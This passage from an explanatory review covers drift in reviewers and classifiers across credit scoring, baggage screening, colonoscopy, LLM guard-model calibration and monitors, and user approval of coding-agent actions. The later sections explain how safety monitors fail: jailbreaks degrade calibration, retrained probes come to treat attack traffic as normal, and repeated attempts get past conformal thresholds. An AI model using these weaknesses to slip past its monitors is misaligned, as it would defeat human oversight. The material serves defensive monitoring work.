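| E | Tests miss medium or strong artificial drift | The tests are too weak to support strong claims about drift |
| F | Tests find only strong artificial drift | Subtle drift may have gone unnoticed |
| G | All tests on real data are stable, and the positive control works | There is limited evidence of harmful drift |

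More than one rule can apply. An oracle gap counts as small if it is below 0.02 and large if it is 0.05 or more. Calibration is poor if the expected calibration error exceeds 0.05, among other criteria.

For the 2016 loans, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.66, no worse than on held-out loans from 2013. The oracle gaps were small (0.008 to 0.016). But the expected calibration error was between 0.071 and 0.081, and a new intercept reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.029. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits rule B, with a sensitivity limit close to rule F. The credit-card comparison looked more like rule A.

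The positive control shows how much the tests could have missed. Its medium setting changed 4.6% of the default labels, but the oracle gap did not rise enough to count as detection. The strong setting changed 9.2%, and only the random forests clearly detected it. All the models already ranked borrowers rather weakly, which makes further weakening harder to notice.

The higher default rate in 2016 may not reflect riskier borrowers either, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still being repaid when its observation period ended. Suppose 150 of 1,000 loans will eventually default, but when the period ends, 100 have defaulted, 300 have been repaid and 600 are still being repaid. Removing those 600 leaves 100 defaults among 400 loans, so the default rate appears to be 25% instead of 15%. The LendingClub data lack the dates and loan terms needed to check whether this happened. If it did,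 recalibrating the model would build the distortion into its scores.

Shoeibi and colleagues also suggest an action for each pattern, such as testing a practical recalibration before retraining under rule B, but they did not test whether these actions work. Their own recalibration used the 2016 outcomes, which a bank would not have when deciding on those loans. They tried the protocol on only one dataset. The protocol does not examine overrides, so a bank using it would have to check separately whether underwriters had changed which applicants received loans.

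## Baggage screening and colonoscopy: change in the reviewers themselves

Airports have even fewer outcomes than banks for judging an individual reviewer, since a screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and count how many the screeners catch.

In these baggage experiments, the screeners had no risk score to follow, so any drift came from them. In colonoscopy, doctors work with software that marks suspicious growths, so researchers can study whether doctors lose skill when they use it.

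### Threat image projection

The airports' method is called *threat image projection*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works for hand luggage. The system takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb, chooses a position and angle for it, and merges it with the image of a real bag. It has to match the inserted image's colour and brightness to the weapon's material and to whatever overlaps it. Where screeners cannot see the actual bags, as with much hold baggage, the airport can show a complete image prepared in advance.

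The screener has a limited time to respond. A message then shows whether they caught the projected threat, and one also appears if they stop a hand-luggage bag without one. An airport can calculate the hit rate, which is the share of projected threats caught, for each screener and period. It averaged 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

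A screener can raise their hit rate by stopping more bags, so the airport also needs to measure their false-alarm rate. Once the airport excludes alarms for real prohibited items such as liquids, nearly every alarm on a bag without a projected threat is false, because real weapons are so rare. Suppose two screeners both catch 88% of projected threats, but one stops 5% of harmless bags and the other stops 20%. Their sensitivities (d′) are 2.8 and 2.0, so the first is much better at telling weapons from other objects.

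### Why people miss rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching images become much less accurate when targets are rare, which is known as the *prevalence effect*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold in an artificial baggage-screening task. In a 2007 experiment with realistic X-ray images, Wolfe's group found that people missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when only 2% did. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) notes that false alarms fell at the same time and sensitivity did not change significantly.

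The table applies the signal detection formulas to this experiment. The hit rates are the observed ones, but the false-alarm rates are assumed.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets common | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Targets rare, people more lenient | 54% | 2.2% | 2.11 | 0.96 |
| Targets rare, people less sensitive | 54% | 10% | 1.38 | 0.59 |

In the first row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives d′ = 2.12 and c = 0.22. The 2007 results resemble the second row, where the hit and false-alarm rates both fall. In the third row, only the hit rate falls.

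These formulas assume that harmful and harmless cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. For baggage images, experiments with security officers suggest that z(H) changes by only about 0.6 for each one-unit change in z(F). If so, reviewers whose hit rate fell from 80% to 54% only because they became more lenient would have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, and their d′ would appear to rise to 2.6. If d′ stays level while reviewers become more lenient, they may therefore have lost sensitivity.

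The effect also works in reverse. When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, people raised more false alarms, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. They did not give the frequent "target present" answers any faster, which is evidence against the idea that the prevalence effect comes only from rushing the common answer.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 newly trained screeners and found that they too became more lenient when targets were rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Rare targets made people more lenient by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no consistent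 change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

People who expect to find nothing may also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Other misses are slips, in which a person presses the usual "clear" button before they can stop themselves. People can catch some of these slips if they can correct their last answer, so an undo button might help in some review systems.

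Most other remedies have worked poorly. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing responses and having people work in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Detection improved only when they inserted short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

### Opposite predictions for the override rate

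People sometimes become stricter when harm becomes rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale, without feedback. As one category became rarer, they widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Someone looking for threatening faces, for example, might begin to count fairly neutral ones as threatening. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

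The reviewer in the first section's example released 64% of flagged cases when 30% of them were harmful. Suppose the harmful share falls to 10%, perhaps because the score has become less accurate, while the reviewer's sensitivity stays at 2.0.

| Situation | H | F | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 30% harmful | 84% | 16% | 64% |
| After, reviewer unchanged | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| After, prevalence effect | 69% | 7% | 87% |
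| After, category widens | 93% | 31% | 63% |

The change in cases alone raises the override rate to 77%. The prevalence effect raises it further, and the reviewer releases 31% of harmful cases instead of 16%. If the category widens instead, the override rate stays close to its original level. A manager might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the share of harmless cases the reviewer stopped had nearly doubled.

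Feedback strongly influences which of these happens. When people learn after each case whether they were right, most of the feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, and they come to expect harmless cases. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each case was associated with a larger shift towards leniency. Summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but all six results for summaries came from a single publication. Without feedback, people who often answer "harmless" may start to doubt their idea of what harm looks like and widen it.

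The evidence for widening is stronger in sorting tasks than in searches. In studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the shift towards leniency but did not reliably make people stricter. The effect can be small even in sorting tasks, as in an experiment with skin lesions. A reviewer who judges whole cases on a graded scale and rarely learns the outcomes is probably more at risk of widening than one who searches images for a distinct object.

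The content of the feedback matters too. In a mammography task run by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too strict, even though cancers were rare. A bank might make its underwriters too strict in a similar way if it tells them about every default but never about the good customers they refused.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can become cancerous. Detection software draws a box around a suspected polyp on the screen, and the doctor decides whether it is a polyp. The doctor also has to find polyps that the software misses, so the procedure still depends on the doctor's unaided skill.

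Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined that skill in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises the study's design and results. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI: 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

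The review warns that seasonal variation, longer trends or a change in patients could explain the fall, because nobody randomised the use of AI. For the period after the software arrived, the study counted only colonoscopies done without it. If doctors had used AI on half their patients, and adenomas were easier to find in that half, the detection rate among the rest could have fallen without any loss of skill. Rates of 34.4% in the first half and 22.4% in the rest would produce the whole decline while leaving the average at 28.4%. The adjustment would remove this bias only if it covered the relevant differences between patients.

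The result is also less precise than it looks. The confidence interval for the fall almost exactly matches one that treats every procedure as independent, but 19 doctors performed them all, and a change in a few doctors' habits could affect many procedures. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment, also urges caution.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after the software is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first before they had the software, then with it, and finally after they lost it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

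| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before they had it. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting decline as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) is therefore unlikely in this group, at least for polyps of this size. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill while they alternate between working with and without AI, then regain it after they stop using AI.

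The trial may also have been a weak test of skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors benefited, but the average procedure in the last phase took place 17 months later than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have offset any loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

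Other follow-up studies found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not worsen over three years of AI use, though ordinary learning could again have contributed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak, and it is still unclear whether doctors temporarily do worse without AI.

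A hospital could test this by switching the software off for randomly chosen patients, so that doctors couldn't choose the easier cases for either group. The hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the 5% significance level. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial performed 325 in one phase, so a hospital could realistically monitor a department this way, but not each doctor.

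### How far to trust seeded test items

Projected threats are seeded test items, and they measure detection well only if they resemble real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because of a visual fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or because the weapon was somewhere they thought no terrorist would hide one. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

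Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so the hit rate likely overstates the share of real weapons screeners would find. If screeners caught 98% of the unrealistic images, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught about 83% of the others. The hit rate can still help compare screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

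Covert tests can give very different results from projected images. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that US airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a 2015 internal test. That figure is not directly comparable with a hit rate, because a covert test can involve the whole checkpoint and the testers choose how to hide the items. But an airport that relied only on projected images could badly overestimate its security.

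Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If an airport projects a threat image onto one bag in 50, screeners see threats in 2% of bags instead of almost none. This is partly the purpose, and CREST, a security research centre, says seeding keeps officers searching for rare threats. But the measured hit rate applies only while seeding continues at that level. An institution that tests one team more often than another could also mistake the resulting difference in strictness for a difference in skill.

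Making one kind of target common may not help people find another kind. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner added common targets to the search in 2005, people still missed the very rare ones 52% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game and also found very poor detection of the rarest items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

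What people learn from practice can be just as specific. In McCarley, Kramer and colleagues' *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, volunteers searched for knives over five sessions and became better at recognising them, but not at scanning the bag. Their improvement did not carry over when the knives changed size, according to innovations-report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. A rising hit rate may therefore mean only that screeners have learned the airport's stock of images. The airport can check this by keeping some kinds of threat out of training and regular projection, projecting them only occasionally, and reporting the hit rate for those threats separately.

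Even realistic seeded cases give little information about one reviewer over a short period. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases a day and two are seeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reviewer's hit rate from 88% to 80%, the institution would need about 330 seeded cases in each period it compares, so each period would last about eight months. Pooling ten reviewers would supply the same number in less than a month, but could hide one person's decline.

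A minimum hit rate can also penalise good reviewers by chance. If the minimum is 80%, a reviewer with a true hit rate of 85% will fall below it in about 12% of periods with 50 test items each. An institution could require a second poor result before ordering retraining, but a reviewer who had really got worse would then keep working longer before being retrained.

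## Safety classifiers for language models: calibration under changing traffic

Like an airport, a company that runs a language model has to find rare threats, but it can give its reviewers a learned score. A second model, called a *safety classifier* or *guard model*, assigns this score to users' prompts, the main model's replies, or the *tool calls* an AI agent uses to search files or run programs. In this section, an override is a reviewer's decision to release something the classifier flagged.

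### How a raw score becomes a block or a referral

Many guard models are themselves language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a word, the model gives each candidate a raw number called a *logit*. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for that of "safe", the probability is

P(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

If u is 3 and s is 1, the probability is 88%. A company might block messages above 95%, send those between 50% and 95% to a reviewer, and let the rest through, in which case this message would go to a reviewer.

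Fixed thresholds like these make sense only if the probabilities are accurate for the company's own traffic. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, but the company uses it on traffic in which only one message in 1,000 is harmful. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same as before, the odds of harm at every score are about 1,000 times lower. A message scored 95% then has about a 2% chance of being harmful, so blocking messages with that score blocks about 50 harmless ones for each harmful one.

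### The calibration of nine guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine openly available guard models on 12 public datasets. It reports expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence in its verdicts with the share that were right. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts (14.4%) and MD-Judge the lowest on replies (11.4%). The highest average was about 28% for both tasks. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most verdicts with confidence above 90%.

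*Jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, made calibration worse. WildGuard still classified them well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.) But its calibration error was 34.9%, so a company that looked only at F1 would have set its thresholds using badly wrong probabilities. Calibration errors were generally smaller for replies than for prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the prompt more than it changes the reply.

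Calibration also depended on which model wrote the replies. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Some of this spread may be chance, because dividing one test set among ten models leaves fewer replies for each. Still, upgrading a company's main model could make an unchanged classifier less well calibrated. The company can check calibration before the switch by having people label a sample of the new model's replies.

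In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave three Llama-Guard models blank replies, which are harmless whatever the prompt was. After safe prompts, the classifiers gave the blank reply an average probability of about 62% of being safe. After unsafe prompts, the averages were between 16% and 29%. The reply score therefore partly reflects the prompt, which may be one reason why the guarded model matters. If that model were replaced by one that refused more harmful requests, the classifier might keep flagging the harmless refusals, and reviewers would override it more often.

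### What recalibration achieved

*Temperature scaling* divides both logits by a number T. With T = 2, the 88% in the first example becomes 73%. This multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, so it corrects the calibration slope and leaves the intercept unchanged. It can reduce overconfidence, but it cannot correct for a change in how common harm is, because a score of 50% stays at 50%.

Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average error on replies fell for eight of the nine models, by between 0.5 and 3.3 percentage points, and rose by 3.1 points for MD-Judge.

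*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled data. It treats any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank prompt as bias. To correct for this, it divides each probability for a real prompt by the matching probability for the blank one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Llama-Guard2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction would raise another prompt's probability of being unsafe from 10% to about 91%.

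The method lowered the average error on prompts for five of six models, but it can also increase error on individual datasets. WildGuard's error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The correction probably pushed most messages towards "unsafe", which is right only when nearly all of them are harmful. After correction, every model's average error was at least 14%, whichever method was used.

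### Estimating errors without fresh labels

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a classifier's internal state to estimate whether its verdict is wrong. A team first collects examples for which it knows whether the classifier's verdict agreed with the company's written policy. It then trains a *probe*, a small logistic regression that takes the internal state as input and estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts get separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The system reverses the verdict if the estimated probability of error is above 50%.

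On one of two datasets, a probe that read the classifier's internal state caught 70% of the harmful items that Llama-Guard-3 had passed, but it also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%. A probe that read only the classifier's confidence score caught 22% of the missed items, because the classifier had passed most of them with high confidence. If a company refers only uncertain cases to human reviewers, they would rarely see these misses for the same reason. To read the internal state, a company must host the classifier or have some other access to its internals.

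The probes also make it possible to monitor the classifier without new labels. If the average estimated error among 1,000 "safe" verdicts is 3%, about 30 of them should be wrong. This estimate is reliable only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and drift can make them miscalibrated. For example, if the probes scored a new kind of attack the same way as ordinary traffic, the estimate would stay the same even if the classifier missed many of those attacks.

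The alarm rule works as follows:

1. For each type of verdict, one counter records the items whose estimated chance of a correct verdict is below 50%, and another records those below 95%.
2. The first 2,000 items set the normal rate for each counter.
3. Each counter then accumulates evidence that its rate has risen, much as a CUSUM chart does.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when any of the four counters crosses its threshold.

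Sandoval and Topcu set the thresholds by replaying drift-free traffic, allowing a 30% chance of a false alarm over 19,000 items. They then tested the monitor on Llama-Guard-3 with ten categories of harm absent from the probes' training data. In each test stream, one category rose steadily from zero to 30% of traffic. They compared the results with those of two standard monitors set to the same false-alarm allowance. Score-KS tests for a change in the distribution of scores, and ATC counts low-confidence verdicts.

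| Monitor | Attack streams detected | Median attack rate at first alarm | Drift-free streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-conditional | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Score-KS | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

ATC failed because the share of low-confidence verdicts rose from 6.1% in its calibration data to 7.3% in later drift-free traffic. The regime-conditional monitor raised its alarm about 1,200 items before score-KS did, but it also raised more false alarms despite having an equal allowance. Score-KS might therefore have been just as fast with a looser threshold. The 90 drift-free streams were variations of a single stream, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than if the streams had been independent.

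The attacks were also large, and about 420 attack items had arrived by the median alarm. Where one message in 1,000 is harmful, a campaign could multiply the number of harmful messages tenfold and still make up only 1% of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu did not test drift as it arises in live use.

After an alarm, the team labels 300 recent items at a time and retrains the probes. This brought performance back to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 trials, and the median number of labels used across all trials was 600. Each repaired monitor then treated the attack traffic as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of successive attacks, and two ended with an attack that raised no alarm. In one of them, more than half of the traffic that the monitor treated as normal was by then attack material. A company can guard against this by also comparing current traffic with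 the original reference.

### Monitoring that remains valid however often it is checked

Human labels provide a check that does not depend on the probes. For weekly checks, a team can use an anytime-valid monitor, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit δ.

GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a statistical software library, explains the method as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose a company tolerates errors in 10% of the classifier's verdicts. In a simple version, a gambler starts with one unit of money. Each time a person checks a verdict, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.8 if the verdict was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

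0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. If the team raises an alarm at 20 units, its total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

At an error rate of 30%, the gambler would typically reach 20 units after about 20 checked verdicts. At 20%, it would take about 110, and smaller bets would be faster. Because nobody knows the size of the drift in advance, GLIDE averages over bets of many sizes. From these it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate after t batches:

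L = R − u/t

R is the average of the batch estimates so far, and u solves

∫₀¹ exp(βu + [ln(1 − β) + β] · V) dβ = 1/δ

Here β is the size of the bet, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each batch's estimate and a prediction made from earlier batches. Noisier batches increase V, which lowers the bound. The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds the tolerated error rate.

The protection against false alarms delays detection. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that invents facts in 28% of conversations, within the company's tolerance of 30%. Each week an automatic judge assesses 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. Over 50 weeks without drift, separate weekly tests raised four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor, with its total false-alarm probability limited to 30%, raised none.

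In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The alarm was late partly because the monitor tracks the average since launch, which did not pass 30% until week 25.

The longer a classifier's error rate has been stable, the more slowly its average since launch reflects a change. If the error rate is 5% for 100 weeks and then rises to 15%, the average takes 43 weeks to exceed 8%. After ten stable weeks, it would take five weeks. GLIDE suggests averaging over recent batches instead. If a team does this by restarting the monitor, each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

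*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitor designed to ignore changes in traffic that do not harm performance. It can track calibration as well as accuracy, and it works with labels that arrive late. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents an anytime-valid monitor specifically for calibration, which also estimates when a change began.

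### Correcting automatic judgements with a few human labels

People can check only a small share of traffic, while an automatic judge can assess far more. *Prediction-powered* monitoring combines the two. For each batch, the estimated error rate is

R̂ = H + λ(J₁ − J₀)

H is the error rate people find in a small random sample. J₀ is the rate the judge reports for that sample, and J₁ is the rate it reports for the rest of the batch. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the judge.

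Suppose people check 100 verdicts and find 12 wrong, while the judge marks 18 of the same verdicts wrong. The judge also marks 15% of another 2,000 verdicts wrong. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 15% − 18% = 9%. The small sample happened to have a higher error rate than the rest of the batch, and the judge's figures correct for this. A constant bias in the judge cancels out because it affects both of the judge's error rates equally. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with people's, and the team chooses λ well, the 100 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 190 would without the judge.

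The anytime-valid guarantee still holds if the team sets λ using only earlier batches. The sample that humans label must also be random. Labels from reviewers' ordinary work do not meet this requirement, because reviewers mainly see messages that the classifier flagged.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested the method on a language model that answered exam-style questions. Each time step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. After they introduced harder questions, the model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only human labels raised one at about step 530. With an adjustable λ, the alarm came earlier when the judge was better, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and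 at step 509 with a much smaller model.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* simulated 250 streams and also found that monitors detected drift faster with a judge. Separate tests on each batch exceeded the false-alarm limit, while both anytime-valid monitors stayed well below it. However, the simulated true error rate was 30% even before the drift.

Harmful messages are rare, which makes misses hard to count. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of them, about one in 5,000 of the messages it passes is harmful. Reviewers who checked 10,000 passed messages at random would find two misses on average. If the miss rate doubled, they would find four on average, but they would also find four or more about 14% of the time if the classifier had not changed. Sampling more heavily among suspicious messages helps if the team weights the results to match,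 but it finds few of the harmful messages that the classifier confidently scored as safe. Teams can measure detection with less review work by adding known harmful prompts to the traffic, provided they replace those prompts as attackers' methods change.

### Conformal thresholds and how drift breaks them

A *conformal threshold* sets the cut-off so that the average risk stays below a chosen limit, as long as future cases resemble past ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the idea to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. They give every step of a run a risk score and combine the scores:

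S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

Three steps scored 10% each give a combined score of 27%. The system accepts a run if its combined score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by retrieving new documents, declining to answer or sending the run to a person.

To choose the threshold, the team takes n past runs and finds out which of them failed. It then picks the highest threshold for which

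(accepted failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk limit. With 199 past runs and a limit of 8%, the threshold may let through at most 15 failures. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next run fails too.

The guarantee is that the next run has at most an 8% chance of being both accepted and a failure. It requires past and future runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The limit is calculated over all runs, including those the system stops. If the system stops 60 of every 100 runs, eight failures among the 40 it accepts would still meet the limit, although 20% of accepted runs would have failed.

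Drift breaks the guarantee because the threshold stays fixed. If tools become less reliable and accepted runs fail twice as often, the risk in the example rises from about 7.5% to 15%. Opoku and Banahene simulated such a change with a limit of 8%. The risk rose to 10.4% when the threshold used only a score for the final answer. It was 1.3% when the threshold used the scores of all steps, but the system intervened in 64% of runs instead of 57%. In a test on public reading-comprehension questions, the final-answer threshold let through failures in 31.7% of runs after retrieval became harder. The step-based threshold let through almost none, but the system intervened in 68% of runs instead of 45%.

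The step-based threshold stayed within the limit in these tests, but the guarantee no longer applied to it either. For runs that have drifted, Opoku and Banahene add a margin to the limit, and this margin grows with the estimated distance between old and new runs. In one test the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, which would raise an 8% limit to about 75%, although the actual risk was 0.3%. A margin that large is useful mainly as a warning that the team needs new calibration data.

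Attackers deliberately violate exchangeability by repeating the attempts that work and dropping the rest. Even before they learn anything, they can improve their odds by trying often. If a threshold lets through 1% of hostile attempts, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### When the policy behind the labels changes

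All these methods treat a set of labels as the truth, but the labels depend on a written policy that the company can change. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flagged messages with an average stated risk of 40%. They stop 400 and release 600. The company then decides to allow a type of content that accounts for 100 of the 400. On the same messages, the override rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the observed-to-expected ratio falls from 1 to 0.75. The scores now look too high and the reviewers look more lenient, although the classifier has not changed and the reviewers are applying the new policy correctly.

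A company may also add a rule that its classifier was not trained on. Sandoval and Topcu added one that counted a reply as a violation if it agreed to help with a harmful request, even if the reply itself contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, the detection rate of two classifiers that had not been trained on this rule was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of their usual rules. Training probes on the new policy reduced the gap to less than two points, with no need to retrain the classifiers.

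Whether such a correction counts as an improvement depends on whose labels a company uses. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano, a language model, to apply the written policy and produce their main labels. On one dataset, their correction raised WildGuard's agreement with these labels from 93.2% to 94.5%, but lowered its agreement with the dataset's human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. If a company replaced its human labellers with an automatic judge, or one judge with another, its measured error could therefore change even on identical traffic.

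To separate these effects from drift, a company can record the policy version and the labeller with every label, and have a fixed sample of old messages relabelled when either changes. In the example, relabelling the original 1,000 messages would show that the new policy accounts for the whole change. The company can also mix some old messages into the ordinary queue at regular intervals to check whether reviewers have begun to interpret an unchanged policy differently.

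## Approval of AI agents' actions: overrides by users

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and they can ask the user's permission before an action. The user is then the reviewer, whereas the people who review flagged messages usually work for the company that runs the model. An override here is a user's refusal of a permission request. A basic permission prompt shows no risk score, so the request itself serves as a recommendation to go ahead.

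### What each response records

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and according to OpenAI it asks for approval when it needs to go outside that area.

| Response | What the log shows | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | One agreement | Whether the user read the request |
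| Refuse | One override | Whether the user objects to this action or to the whole approach |
| Interrupt the agent | A stop partway through its work | Whether the user saw a danger or only a mistake |
| Switch to automatic approval | No further decisions | Whether the user would have refused any later action |

Automatic approval can change the approval rate even if the user's judgement stays the same. Suppose a user receives 100 requests, approves the 90 routine ones and refuses three of the ten unusual ones. The approval rate is 97%. If the user then sets a rule that allows the routine actions, only the ten unusual requests remain, and the rate falls to 70%.

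Many users also approve requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Among those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. To study how users' behaviour changes with experience, the company used interactive Claude Code sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared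 with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

Anthropic concludes from a study that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder concludes from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but only to 9% of turns.

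Interruptions per turn could also rise because turns contain more actions, even if users watch no more closely than before. A user with a 0.5% chance of interrupting at each action would interrupt about 5% of turns with ten actions and 9% of turns with 19.

Complacency alone would explain more automatic approval but not more interruptions. However, users do not always interrupt because they see danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers: 65% intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions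 without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Users may therefore get better at steering the work while paying less attention to dangerous commands.

Easier tasks don't explain this well, because they should also need fewer interruptions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may instead attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Across its other customers' agents, however, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

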